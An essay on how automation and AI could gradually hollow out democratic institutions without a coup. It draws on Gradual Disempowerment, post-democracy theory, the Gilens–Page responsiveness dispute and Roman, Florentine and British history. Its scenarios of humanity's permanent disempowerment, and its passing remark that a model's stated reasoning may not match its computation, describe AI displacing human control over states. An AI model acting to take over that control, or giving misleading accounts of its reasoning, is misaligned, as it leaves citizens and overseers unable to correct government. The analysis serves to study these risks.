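# How automation could hollow out a democracy without a coup

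## What hollowing out means, and how it differs from a coup

A democracy hollows out when its institutions keep their legal form and routines but lose their effect on what the state does. Elections take place on schedule, parliament passes laws and courts hear cases, yet policy, enforcement and revenue no longer depend much on them. This worry predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. Its best-known name is probably "post-democracy", Colin Crouch's term for a system in which elections go on while a small elite governs. With AI, power could instead pass to systems that settle cases, bring in money and draft rules, without anyone seizing it.

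Imagine a country in that condition. Voters choose a parliament every four years, and turnout is respectable. A family applies for housing support and gets an answer in seconds from software that weighs its income, its rent and a risk score. Cameras and bank records generate most fines. Formulas adjust the budget each year for prices and population. Ministers introduce bills written by a drafting system, and members of parliament use a similar system to summarise them. If the family loses its housing support, it can appeal, but the judge receives an explanation that nobody in the courtroom can test. When the governing party loses an election, the new ministers keep the software because the offices that once did the work by hand closed years ago. The family applies again and gets the same answer.

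Real governments are a long way from that country, though nearly all of them have started using the tools. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey by the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, found AI in at least one area of central government in 35 of 36 member countries. Thirty-one used it for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 in policymaking and 12 in oversight. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, and neither Germany nor the United States took part. In the separate US inventory, the Office of Management and Budget listed 3,611 uses at 56 federal agencies in April 2026, 1,818 of them in pilot or in service, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That article reports a one-year rise of 105 per cent from 1,757 uses, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600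 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a base of roughly 2,133, which would make the rise about 69 per cent. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA", which reported 425 uses. None of these figures measure how much a government relies on AI, so a country with one chatbot counts the same as a country whose welfare office runs on software. They may also miss the systems that matter most. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a 2025 review of 200 uses that were not presented as a representative sample, cites officials' suggestion that older, narrower systems have become so ordinary that nobody reports them as AI any more.

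### The feedback loop

Democratic feedback is the process by which citizens' reactions to government, through elections, lawsuits and complaints, are supposed to change what government does next. It is divided here into five steps, any of which can stop working without a change in the constitution.

| Step | What has to work | How it can fail while the form survives |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Someone whom voters can remove chooses a rule, and has a real alternative to it | Office-holders approve whatever the drafting system or the formula produces |
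| Execution | Agencies apply the rule that parliament passed, and somebody notices the cases it does not fit | Software applies its own version of the rule, which no legislator has read |
| Effect on people | Those who gain or lose can tell that the state did it, and under which rule | A payment shrinks and the letter gives no reason that the recipient can check |
| Reaction | People can vote, complain, sue, protest or refuse at a cost they can bear, and the message reaches someone with authority | A sorting system closes most complaints before an official sees them |
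| Revised decision | The office-holder has a motive to respond and the practical means to change the system | The minister agrees with the critics, but the contract and the missing staff leave her no other way to run the service |

A break late in the loop makes earlier breaks hard to detect. For example, if complaints never reach the minister, she is unlikely to learn that the software misapplies the rule she signed.

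The idea of government as a loop comes from the work of the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch in the 1960s. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, revives it with three stages: citizens send in demands, institutions process them, and institutions report back in a form that citizens can understand and contest. The five-step version separates execution and effect from the other steps because, judging by the OECD's figures, most of the software is now used there. The draft adds the argument that the whole system can fail at the links between stages even when every stage does its own job properly.

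Its example is a public consultation in which the agency has verified the identity of everyone who writes in, but most people have an AI system write their submission. Officials used to treat length, polish and a well-built argument as rough signs of how much a person knew and cared. Those signs no longer indicate either, so the agency misjudges what the public wants even though every submission is genuine. Volume alone can do similar harm, and has done so without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

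Automated decisions can also be harder to appeal. A caseworker handles hundreds of decisions, but a system can handle millions, so reviewing them one by one becomes impractical. A court can question a human official under oath, but a model's written account of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced the result, and trade secrecy may keep outside experts from examining the system.

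These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't show that it has begun. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues hold that all their failure modes are already visible to some degree, but their evidence is mostly incidents and experiments on individual people. It doesn't include a measured drop in how closely any government's policy follows its citizens' wishes. Policy never followed those wishes very closely, and they concede that well-organised and wealthy groups have long had better access, so any hollowing out would be a matter of degree.

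The same tools might also repair the loop. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) set a possible benefit against each threat they describe. In one experiment they report, language models wrote statements meant to win the widest support in a group of people who disagreed, and participants preferred these to statements written by humans. A ministry could use a similar tool to hear more people than it does now. But ministries may not be adding ways to hear from people as fast as they are automating decisions. In the OECD survey, only 8 of 36 countries had a feedback or complaint mechanism for their use of AI, and 11 audited systems after putting them into service. People can still turn to ordinary courts and ombudsmen.

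### Explicit and implicit control

So far the loop assumes that an office-holder wants to close it. The usual explanation for why she would is that voters can remove her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think this is only part of the explanation, and possibly the smaller part. They distinguish two ways people keep a state roughly in line with what they want.

Explicit control is deliberate steering through channels that exist for that purpose, mainly elections, petitions and courts. Residents of a town exercise it, for example, when they vote out the council that closed their library.

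Implicit control is the influence people have because the state needs their taxes, work and cooperation, whether or not they use it on purpose. For example, a bus driver might move to the next city because the schools there are better. Even though she never petitioned anyone, her old city loses a taxpayer and has a route it cannot staff. If enough drivers leave, the council has to think about schools.

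States have needed people to fill the treasury, staff the offices and serve in the army. They also need most people to obey most rules voluntarily, since no government has the means to force everyone. Rulers had to give something in return, and Kulveit and colleagues interpret mass schooling and wider political rights as partly a result of this exchange. Even dictators need people, at a minimum to run the secret police. If machines come to do the work, generate the taxable income and guard the buildings, rulers will have less reason to give people anything in return. A government could then ignore the vote more easily, without having to abolish it.

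It is hard to establish how much implicit control matters. Kulveit and colleagues note that its significance is hard to recognise because "we have never seen its absence", and for the same reason nobody can test it directly. The closest test is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and does not depend on taxing its citizens' work. One could also argue that a country with honest elections does not need implicit control, because voters can legislate for whatever they used to obtain by being useful. That argument assumes that a vote binds a government that needs nothing else from the voters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt this, because citizens who lost one kind of leverage in the past could usually fall back on another (strikes when parliament was captured, for instance), whereas AI could weaken several kinds at once.

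The two kinds of control would probably fail at different times. Present technology is enough to clog complaint channels and produce explanations that no one can test. Implicit control would fade only if machines took over a large share of the work people do for a living. A country could therefore lose much of its feedback while the treasury still depended on taxing wages. During that period, citizens would still have considerable leverage, though they might not know it.

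A democracy can be hollowed out without the state treating people badly. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls, petty corruption declines and services improve, while citizens and even politicians are less and less involved in decisions. Their full scenario ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The claim that one democracy could be hollowed out is narrower, and it could be true even if their broader one is false.

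### Coups, executive aggrandizement and hollowing out

In *On Democratic Backsliding*, political scientist Bermeo (2016) defines coups as illegal attempts by the military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. She uses the term "executive coup" for cases where the executive suspends the constitution outright to take power in one sweep, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Both kinds happen on an identifiable date, and if they fail, there are people to put on trial. Both became rarer after the Cold War. Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, in Niger, from 2000 to 2013. Her figures for coups in general end in 2014.

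She found that executive aggrandizement was growing instead. In this process, an elected leader legally weakens the checks on his own power one by one. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum approved some two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control of the board that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 82 per cent of voters backed Rafael Correa's plan for a constitutional assembly, which then forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its legislative work. Each change came from a vote or an elected official, so supporters could present it as the will of the people.

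Like aggrandizement, hollowing out is slow and lawful, but it needs no leader who wants it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the pressure comes from ordinary incentives. A government may fear falling behind its rivals, or find software cheaper and more consistent than clerks. The causes would be routine, reasonable decisions, such as signing a procurement contract, freezing hiring or trying to clear a backlog. Bermeo defines backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of democratic institutions. Hollowing out fits that definition poorly, because parliament keeps meeting and no one is attacking it.

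Aggrandizement strengthens the head of government, whereas in a hollowed-out state she may be as unable to change things as everyone else. A rough test is whether she could reverse the arrangement tomorrow if she wished. If she could, power has concentrated in her office and the remedy is to constrain or replace her, but if not, replacing her would change little.

In practice, hollowing out and coups will overlap. Kulveit and colleagues list, as one incentive to automate, that automated systems, unlike officials, do not refuse orders out of conscience or build power bases. That would appeal to a would-be strongman. He might automate the police for that reason, or he might inherit a police force that well-meaning predecessors had automated to save money.

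### What a scenario can show

Automation has not yet fully hollowed out any democracy, so the evidence covers only parts of the process. Exploratory scenarios connect these parts by describing what could follow if certain things happened.

The story's main use is to make a vague fear specific enough to check. In the invented country above, the new ministers kept the software because the old offices had closed. That is a claim about how hard it is to go back, and readers can compare it with what happened when real agencies abandoned an automated system. If the claim turns out to be weak, the story has a branch point there, where events could go in a clearly different direction. The story cannot show that its steps are likely, or that each would lead to the next in a real country with its own newspapers and opposition. A writer can also leave out the people who would have objected, and a reader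 caught up in the plot may not notice.

This is why a scenario carries no probability of its own. Suppose a scenario has six steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened (the numbers are made up). The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12 per cent. Adding any uncertain detail lowers that figure, even though detail tends to make a story more convincing. But if the same outcome could also come about in many other ways, it is much more likely than the scenario. The scenario's probability would therefore be a poor guide to the danger even if someone knew it, and nobody does, because most of the steps have no track record from which to estimate it. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of eventual disempowerment "substantial", but that is a judgement about a whole class of futures, and it depends on the strength of their argument.

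Single links in the chain are easier to forecast than the whole chain. In the latest survey, 13 of 36 OECD countries reported using AI in policymaking. A forecaster can give odds now on whether that share will pass half by 2030, then check the forecast against later data.

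## Theories of institutions that outlive popular control

Determining whether voters have lost influence requires a theory of how institutions can survive while popular control over them fades, and a way to measure that loss. A count of the governments that use AI in policymaking is not enough. Political scientists have tried to develop both the theory and the measure, mostly without automation in mind.

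### Crouch's post-democracy

The British sociologist Colin Crouch described post-democracy in a book published in Italian in 2003 and in English a year later. His retrospective *Post-Democracy and Populism* (2019) describes a process in which the "vital energy" of politics leaves democratic institutions for small private circles of economic and political elites. Crouch told Mark Carrigan, in an interview for a London School of Economics blog, that he modelled the word on "post-industrial". A post-industrial society still makes and uses industrial goods, but its innovation happens elsewhere. Likewise, a post-democratic society still holds elections and changes governments, but new policy comes from other places.

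The main beneficiaries are the people who run large firms, especially banks, and the politicians who work with them. Mareta's *Is it post-democracy; or maybe authoritarian neo/liberalism?* describes one way Crouch thinks this happens, which is that when a state privatises a service, the firm that takes it over gains abilities the state no longer has. Crouch's clearest example is the Greek austerity package, which international authorities designed with an association of leading bankers. Greece still held elections, but voters could not remove the people who had written the terms.

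Crouch claimed only that Western countries were moving toward this condition, not that they had reached it. After the Brexit referendum he told Carrigan, in *Post-democracy, post Brexit*, that there was "far too much lively politics" to say they had arrived. This caution makes his claim hard to test, because a country could move toward the condition for decades without reaching it. But he offered one usable criterion. In a flourishing democracy, movements that no party manager has shaped can still shock the elite into discussing things it would rather avoid. In 2003 he thought that feminism, environmentalism and xenophobic populism had recently done so.

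### Mair and Wolin

Crouch identifies two slow causes, neither of them anyone's fault. Globalisation put the most important economic regulation beyond the reach of national politics, and class and religion, which had once given most people a reason to identify with a party, lost their influence. A miner might have voted for a workers' party because it had fought for his right to vote, but his granddaughter, who works in an office, knows about that fight only from family stories.

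In *Ruling the Void*, the political scientist Peter Mair described citizens and party leaders withdrawing from each other. Citizens vote less, switch parties more easily and give up their memberships, while party leaders settle into the institutions of the state and depend less on their members. In Mair's account, the parties can still govern but no longer carry demands from society into government, so voters can lose control of the state without anyone capturing it.

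The American political theorist Sheldon Wolin used the term "inverted totalitarianism" for a system in which corporate and state power merge while the constitution stays in place. It is inverted because twentieth-century totalitarian regimes kept their populations mobilised behind a leader, whereas this system works best when people stay passive and does not need a dictator.

Crouch, Mair and Wolin disagree most about whether anyone is responsible. In Crouch's account, elites take power that social change has left within their reach. Mair describes politicians who mostly retreat, and Wolin a corporate state that benefits from keeping citizens quiet. If Mair is right, parties might close the gap between politicians and citizens by rebuilding their membership, but if Wolin is right, powerful people would have good reason to stop them. Mareta criticises Crouch for playing down the state's role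 and treating it as almost powerless against economic elites, when states themselves deregulate the economy. Her objection would also apply to automation, since a ministry that cannot work without its software supplier once chose to sign the contract.

### Gilens and Page's measurement

None of these theories comes with a number for how much control citizens have. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), tried to estimate one for the United States. They used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For every question, Gilens estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who stand in for economic elites. His team also recorded which powerful interest groups took a side, and whether the change happened within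 four years. The regression has this form:

policy change = constant + b<sub>1</sub> × average citizens' support + b<sub>2</sub> × affluent citizens' support + b<sub>3</sub> × interest groups' support + error

Each coefficient b estimates how strongly the chance of adoption rises with one group's support while the other two stay the same.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
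|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem influential until the model includes the other two groups, when their coefficient becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero. A proposal had an 18 per cent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45 per cent chance when four in five did. The chance stayed at around 30 per cent however many average citizens were in favour.

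Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. Average citizens still often get the policies they want because richer people want them too, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence". The preferences of the two groups correlate at 0.78 after a correction for survey error.

### The dispute over the result

The overlap in preferences is also the study's main weakness, because when two groups nearly always want the same thing, few cases can show which of them the government listens to.

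Bashir (2015) tested how much this distorts the estimates by generating artificial data with the same correlation between the groups and setting the true influence of average citizens himself. When he set their coefficient to about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still returned practically zero in over a fifth of trials. He calculated that a true value of 0.41 was about 40 per cent as likely as 0.03 to produce the published result. The published estimate of 0.03 is therefore still the better guess of the two, but by less than headlines about American "oligarchy" implied. The raw outcomes also differ much less between the groups than the coefficients do. When at least 80 per cent of median earners wanted a change, they got it 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the affluent.

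*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) instead used the same data to look only at policies on which most middle-income people disagreed with most high-income people. Peter Enns, a persistent critic of Gilens and Page, counts this paper among several studies that found similar responsiveness to different income groups. Bashir also found that the two groups got their way about equally often when they disagreed.

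Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up roughly where the middle class would want it, even on issues that divide it from the wealthy. In his reply, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), Gilens found that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income people to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used only 5.1 per cent of the data. Giving middle-income people the same success rate there would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 per cent of the proposals. Even so few changes could involve a lot of money, because the issues that divide the two groups include trade, taxes and corporate regulation.

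The newest criticism concerns Gilens's earlier work, in which he looked only at policies where the support of rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) split those 723 policies into the ones the affluent supported more than the poor did and the ones they supported less. Within each set, policies with more support among the poor were more likely to be adopted, but this relationship vanished when he combined the sets. This is Simpson's paradox, which arises here because the proposals the affluent liked more were more likely to pass at any given level of support but tended to have low support among the poor. Enns then made artificial data in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, with a coefficient of 0.164 each. Gilens's method returned −0.01 for the poor and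 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as his published 0.02 and 0.46.

Enns concludes that these data cannot be used to determine which income group policy follows, so he does not claim to have shown that the poor have influence. When he removed the paradox from artificial data in which only one group mattered, both groups looked influential. He reaches the same conclusion about the later regression with Page, because it is too sensitive to an uncertain correction for survey error. He does find a clear association between policy and the preferences of the public as a whole, about as large as the one for business groups.

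In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts the point about method but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much. It still seems to him that "rich people rule", and the surveys can neither confirm nor refute this because they don't cover the truly rich. Enns's example of a family at the 90th percentile is two public-school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gelman and Enns agree that influence probably rises steeply above that level. So these statistics don't establish that average Americans have no influence, or that they have as much as the rich.

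### Measuring a loss of control

Even a flawless version of this study would only give the level of control in one period, whereas hollowing out is a decline. Enns uses a standard equation that helps to define what one would have to track:

policy = α + β × preferences + error

Here β is responsiveness, meaning how much policy moves when opinion moves, and α reflects whether the public gets more or less of a policy than it wants. In these terms, a country hollows out when β falls towards zero over the years. People might not mind at first. If an automated welfare system happened to pay what most voters thought fair, policy would match opinion even though β was zero. People would notice the loss only once opinion changed and the payments did not.

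Surveys would also miss much of what software decides. Gilens and Page's data contain only policies prominent enough for a national pollster to ask about, and no pollster asks how a benefits system should treat a missing payslip. One alternative Enns recommends is the audit study, in which researchers send officials almost identical requests and compare the responses. An auditor could test an automated system by submitting the same invented claim before and after parliament changed the law and checking whether the answer changed as intended.

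### Did populism show that elections still bite?

A cruder test of elections is whether votes that established elites disliked have changed anything. By Crouch's 2003 criterion, the populist wave passed this test. He admits that he did not expect xenophobic populism to take the lead to such an extent. Donald Trump won the presidency after starting as an outsider in his own party, two anti-establishment parties came to dominate the Italian parliament, and British voters chose to leave the European Union, which affected nearly every field of policy. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that elections are becoming a charade.

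Crouch welcomes the arrival of such movements but worries about what happens if they stay. Populist leaders claim to speak for a single people and tend to treat courts and parliaments as obstacles to its will. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán used a two-thirds majority to bring the courts under political control. Such an election has a large effect but may reduce the effect of later ones. Crouch also doubts how much of the revolt came from ordinary citizens. A small number of billionaires financed the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that presented itself as grassroots. Another billionaire, Robert Mercer, funded Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked on both the Trump and Brexit campaigns. Crouch ends by describing right-wing populism as "an extreme extension" of post-democracy.

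That conclusion weakens his theory, because if apathy and revolt both count as signs of post-democracy, it is hard to think of an election result that would count against it. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that voters could still throw out established parties and overturn a settled policy, but had more trouble getting a response to what had made them angry. Crouch notes that much of the discontent after the 2008 financial crisis was directed at immigrants and international organisations instead of deregulated finance. Voters' anger reached political leaders, but the decisions that followed often addressed something other than its cause.

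### What automation would change

In all these theories, other people gain or keep the power that citizens lose. Bankers and party leaders can be identified, need staff and quarrel with one another. Even Augustus and the Medici, who kept republican institutions in place while they ruled, depended on allies. Reformers facing such people know whom to vote out, tax or prosecute.

Automation would probably strengthen human elites before it displaced any. A company that runs a country's benefits software is the kind of firm Crouch had in mind, because it can do work that the state no longer can. These theories stop applying only when the elites, like the public, can no longer change the system.

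A regression of policy outcomes on different groups' preferences could in principle distinguish post-democracy from a state hollowed out by automation. Under post-democracy, some group of people should have a high coefficient while the public has a low one. In a hollowed-out state, the coefficients would be low for everyone, including the rich. That pattern would be hard to recognise with present data, because the preferences of Gilens and Page's three groups together account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in which policies the United States adopted.

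## Historical regimes that kept republican forms

Ancient Rome and Renaissance Florence both lived for decades under rulers who kept the offices of a republic running. Nobody polled their citizens, so a regression can't measure how much influence they lost, but historians know how each regime ended. Florence got its republic back for a time, but Rome never did. The two cities can be compared by which offices survived, how the rulers controlled them, who paid the army and the state, and what finally happened. In each city a man or a family took power deliberately, so neither is a case of hollowing out in the strict sense. They are useful mainly as evidence about how long an office can last after losing its power, and what it takes to restore that power.

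### Rome under Augustus

Augustus began as a warlord. He reports in the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti* (*The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*), his record of his career, that he raised his first army at nineteen, on his own initiative and with his own money. By 30 BC he had defeated every rival. Tacitus, in *The Annals*, describes him taking over a world "wearied by civil strife", and Romans who accepted him were comparing him with years of civil war. Rome is therefore a precedent for offices surviving a change of power, but not for such a change starting peacefully.

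Augustus formally returned the state to the Senate and the people in 28 and 27 BC. In chapter 34 of *The Deeds*, he writes that he had held control of everything by universal consent before this transfer. The Senate gave him the name Augustus and hung a golden shield in its meeting house to honour his virtues. From then on, he claims, he surpassed everyone in influence (*auctoritas*) but had no more legal power (*potestas*) than his colleagues in each office. Some translations have "rank" instead of "influence" because early editors had to guess at a missing Latin word until fragments of another copy were found in Asia Minor. The recovered word makes the sentence more candid, since Augustus admits that he was the most influential man in Rome and denies only that he owed this to the powers of any office.

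The denial is roughly true of each office on its own, but misleading about his power as a whole. A consul had an equal colleague, and so did Augustus when he was consul. But he also collected powers that Romans had always kept apart. He had a tribune's power to propose laws and veto the acts of other officials, although he never held that office, and long commands gave him the provinces where most of the legions were based. He took these commands for fixed terms, and Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (56.28) describes him accepting a fifth ten-year term in AD 13 "with seeming reluctance". Augustus was by then too old to attend the Senate often, so he asked for twenty advisers, and the senators formally voted that what he decided with this small group would count as a decision of the whole Senate.

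Paying the army was harder. Soldiers expected a reward when they finished their service, and discontented veterans were dangerous. Earlier commanders had given them land, but this often meant confiscating it from somebody else. In AD 6 Augustus looked for a regular source of money. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 55.25*, reports that everybody resented the attempt and nobody liked any of the proposed taxes. So Augustus opened a separate military treasury with 170 million sesterces of his own money, according to chapter 17 of *The Deeds*. He could afford this because of the spoils of Egypt and a steady flow of bequests, which the biographer Suetonius put at 1.4 billion sesterces. Taxes on inheritances and auction sales then kept the treasury funded. An article by Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy site, interprets the inheritance tax as security for Augustus's rule, since he needed the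 army's loyalty. Three former senior magistrates, drawn by lot, ran the treasury at first, but by Dio's day, two centuries later, the emperor chose them.

After Augustus died in AD 14, his successor Tiberius moved popular elections from the Campus Martius, where citizens voted, to the Senate. According to Tacitus, the emperor had already been deciding the most important contests, though the voters still settled some. The people complained only in "idle talk", and the senators were glad that candidates no longer had to bribe and flatter the public. Tiberius limited himself to recommending four candidates whom nobody could reject. Tacitus was a senator writing about a century later, and he may have underestimated how strongly ordinary people felt. Still, his account makes it plausible that the popular vote was easy to abolish because it had already lost most of its effect and because the senators,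 who were best placed to defend it, benefited from its end.

Rome had at least one clear chance to restore the republic. In AD 41 officers of the imperial guard murdered the emperor Caligula, and senators met to discuss ending the rule of emperors. Other guardsmen had found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding in the palace. Suetonius reports that Claudius promised each of them 15,000 sesterces. The city troops who had at first backed the senators went over to him, and the Senate gave way. The textbook chapter *Classical Roman Empire* points out that the system Augustus founded outlasted him by more than a thousand years, counting the eastern empire.

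### Florence under the Medici

Florence chose its government by lottery. The Signoria, the nine-man board that headed the executive, changed every two months, and citizens saw the short term as a protection against tyranny. Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* describes the procedure, which dated from 1328. A commission voted on which guild members were fit for office, in what was called a scrutiny. Each approved name went onto a slip of paper, and officials kept the slips in leather purses locked in the church of Santa Croce. When a new Signoria was due, an official drew names until he had enough men who could serve, passing over anyone who had held office too recently, had a close relative in office or owed taxes.

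A man could wait decades for his name to come up for high office. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows a surviving slip from 1431 with the name of Zanobi Strozzi, who was then nineteen and too young to serve. His name came up for one of the three highest offices only once, in 1472, and he did not take his seat.

After the scrutiny and before the draw, officials called *accoppiatori* decided which approved names went into which purse. Gilbert explains in *Machiavelli and Guicciardini* (1965) that under the Medici, these officials put in only the names of the family's supporters. The draw could then be random and still produce a friendly government, so the Medici seldom needed to hold office themselves.

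The Medici had a model for this method, which an earlier elite had devised to protect itself. The Florentine state had occasionally used officials called accoppiatori to preselect candidates in the 1340s, and from about 1387 the group in power filled some seats by drawing names from a special small purse reserved for men it trusted. The historian Nicolai Rubinstein, in *The government of Florence under the Medici* (first published in 1966), treats Medici control as a system the family built gradually.

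In 1433 Florence's ruling faction banished Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a rich banking family. A year later a new city government, the Signoria, called an assembly of citizens, which approved a *balìa*, a temporary commission with exceptional powers. The balìa recalled Cosimo and exiled his chief opponent. Florence then vetted citizens for office again and put the names of those eligible in new purses for the draw. The study *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023) argues that these commissions and control of the electoral lists secured the family's domination for decades.

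The old legislative councils could still resist Medici control. Between 1454 and 1458 they declined to renew the electoral controls and even dismissed Cosimo's friend, the scholar Poggio Bracciolini, as chancellor, according to a Reviews in History review of John Najemy's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575*. Cosimo waited until King Alfonso of Aragon, who might have intervened on his opponents' side, died in 1458 before backing a move to restore his position. Rubinstein's *Italian political thought, 1450-1530* dates the consolidation of Medici ascendancy to that year. A second challenge, against Cosimo's son Piero in 1465 and 1466, also failed.

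In 1478 conspirators killed Giuliano de' Medici in the cathedral, but his brother Lorenzo escaped. Probably as a result, the regime created a Council of Seventy in 1480, which took over some of the Signoria's powers. The Medici could now both influence who sat in an office and move decisions away from it while the lottery continued.

The Medici never had an army of their own comparable to the Roman legions. Their bank was the most powerful in fifteenth-century Europe, according to de Roover's *The Rise and Decline of the Medici Bank* (1963), and its money bought them influence. But the Florentine republic raised taxes and loans in its own name, and a board called the Ten ran its wars.

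The regime fell in 1494, after Charles VIII of France invaded Italy. Lorenzo's son, another Piero, went to meet Charles without telling the Signoria and surrendered three fortified towns, as a French edition of Machiavelli's *Discursus florentinarum rerum* recounts. Leading families already disliked Piero's princely manner, and in November the city expelled him. In December it set up a Great Council of more than 3,000 men, modelled on the one in Venice. The council had to approve every law and tax, and it soon began choosing officials, who had previously been drawn by lot.

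This was far from modern democracy. Florence had perhaps 70,000 people, but only men whose names had been drawn earlier for the three highest offices, or who had an immediate family member whose name had been, could sit on the council. The council held almost no debates. A speaker could address it when a rejected bill came back for a second vote, but only to defend the bill. Gilbert mentions the astonishment when one man rose to defend a tax and attacked it instead.

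Historians disagree about how much power changed hands in Florence after 1494. According to Reviews in History, Rubinstein's work suggests that the elite kept a decisive voice. Najemy gives more weight to the *popolo*, the shopkeepers, craftsmen and notaries below the great families. He thinks the elite offered the Great Council because it feared them and hoped to save its own position, but then lost control of the elections. If Rubinstein is right, Florence recovered its institutions more fully than popular control.

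The restored republic lasted eighteen years, until the Medici returned in 1512. They abolished the Great Council and wrecked its hall. A shopkeeper wrote in his diary that the damage pained the city almost more than the fall of the government. The Medici lost power again in 1527, and Florentines held out for months against the armies of the pope and the emperor. After the republic's defeat in 1530, the Medici ruled as princes.

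### The British Crown

Britain kept the forms of a monarchy while power moved towards Parliament. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided the system into "dignified" parts, which win people's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. Queen Victoria headed the dignified parts. The main efficient part was the cabinet, a committee of ministers who depended on a majority in the House of Commons. Bagehot thought the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. She could still advise and warn her ministers.

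No single law made this change. Bills still need the monarch's assent, but the last monarch to refuse it was Queen Anne in 1708. Much of the shift happened because, after 1689, the Crown could not lawfully raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, so it came to need ministers who could win votes there. That settlement followed a civil war and a Dutch invasion, so the change began no more peacefully in Britain than in Rome.

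Bagehot also thought that many people believed the Queen really governed, and that the cabinet benefited from their loyalty to her. Augustus used the Senate in a similar way, because its approval gave his decisions an authority that his army could not. An elected parliament could end up in the same position. Citizens who still respected it as the place where the country makes its choices might accept decisions it no longer made.

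### Why Florence recovered and Rome did not

The most likely explanation is that rulers can permanently ignore a republic's institutions only if they have their own soldiers and money. This combines the idea of implicit control with rentier state theory.

| | Rome | Florence | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the soldiers | The emperor, who also founded the fund for their retirement | The republic's boards, except when foreign armies intervened | Parliament had to approve any army in peacetime |
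| Who could refuse money or new powers | The Senate in theory, but hardly anyone in practice | The old councils, and the Great Council after 1494 | Parliament |
| What happened | The emperors stayed | The republic returned in 1494 and again in 1527, then fell for good in 1530 | Power moved from the Crown to Parliament |

Control of soldiers best explains these cases. When the emperor died in AD 41, the Senate still functioned and its members wanted to govern through it, but the Praetorian Guard had its own candidate and the other troops followed the guard. In 1494 Piero de' Medici had no comparable force to hold Florence against its citizens.

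Augustus was very rich, but he still needed taxpayers, since the military treasury soon depended largely on taxes. Romans hated the idea of new taxes but paid them because they had no institution through which they could safely refuse. Taxpayers' influence depended on whether they could withhold consent, not just on whether the state needed their money. A government could depend on taxes from wages and still stop listening to wage earners if they had no way to act together.

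Florence also shows that rulers' dependence on citizens does not guarantee a republic's recovery. The Medici relied on the republic's taxes and councils for sixty years, and the councils' refusal in the 1450s shook the regime without ending it. The regime fell only after a French invasion and a bad mistake by Piero. Foreign armies then restored the Medici twice, Spanish troops in 1512 and imperial troops in 1530. The evidence better supports the claim that the Medici's dependence left their opponents able to act when a crisis came.

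Fading memory does not seem to explain the difference between Rome and Florence. Tacitus remarks that by the end of Augustus's reign, few people were left who had seen the republic. But Augustus had ruled for a little over forty years and the Medici for sixty, so memory of the republic should have faded more in Florence.

Practice may have mattered more. Throughout those sixty years Florentine families kept entering their sons in scrutinies, and members of some families sat on boards. When a republic replaced the Medici in 1494, the city therefore had people who knew how its offices worked. It also used the records of past draws, which the Medici had rigged, to decide who could join the Great Council. Rome kept its Senate and magistrates too, but ordinary citizens had lost their part in choosing them. This suggests that an empty form helps a later recovery more if many people still take part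 in it, though one city's experience is weak evidence for this.

Three cases cannot separate these explanations. Rome differed from Florence in its army, its recent civil war and its size, and any of these could account for the outcome. Florence's political class could meet in one hall as a council of 3,000, but no similar body could have represented an empire stretching from Spain to Syria. The cases are also famous because the old forms lasted. Rulers who tried the same thing and failed within a year are easier to overlook, so these examples probably make façades seem more durable than they are. All three systems also excluded women and most men from power. Modern democracies have far more voters, and they have parties and newspapers that could organise resistance sooner.

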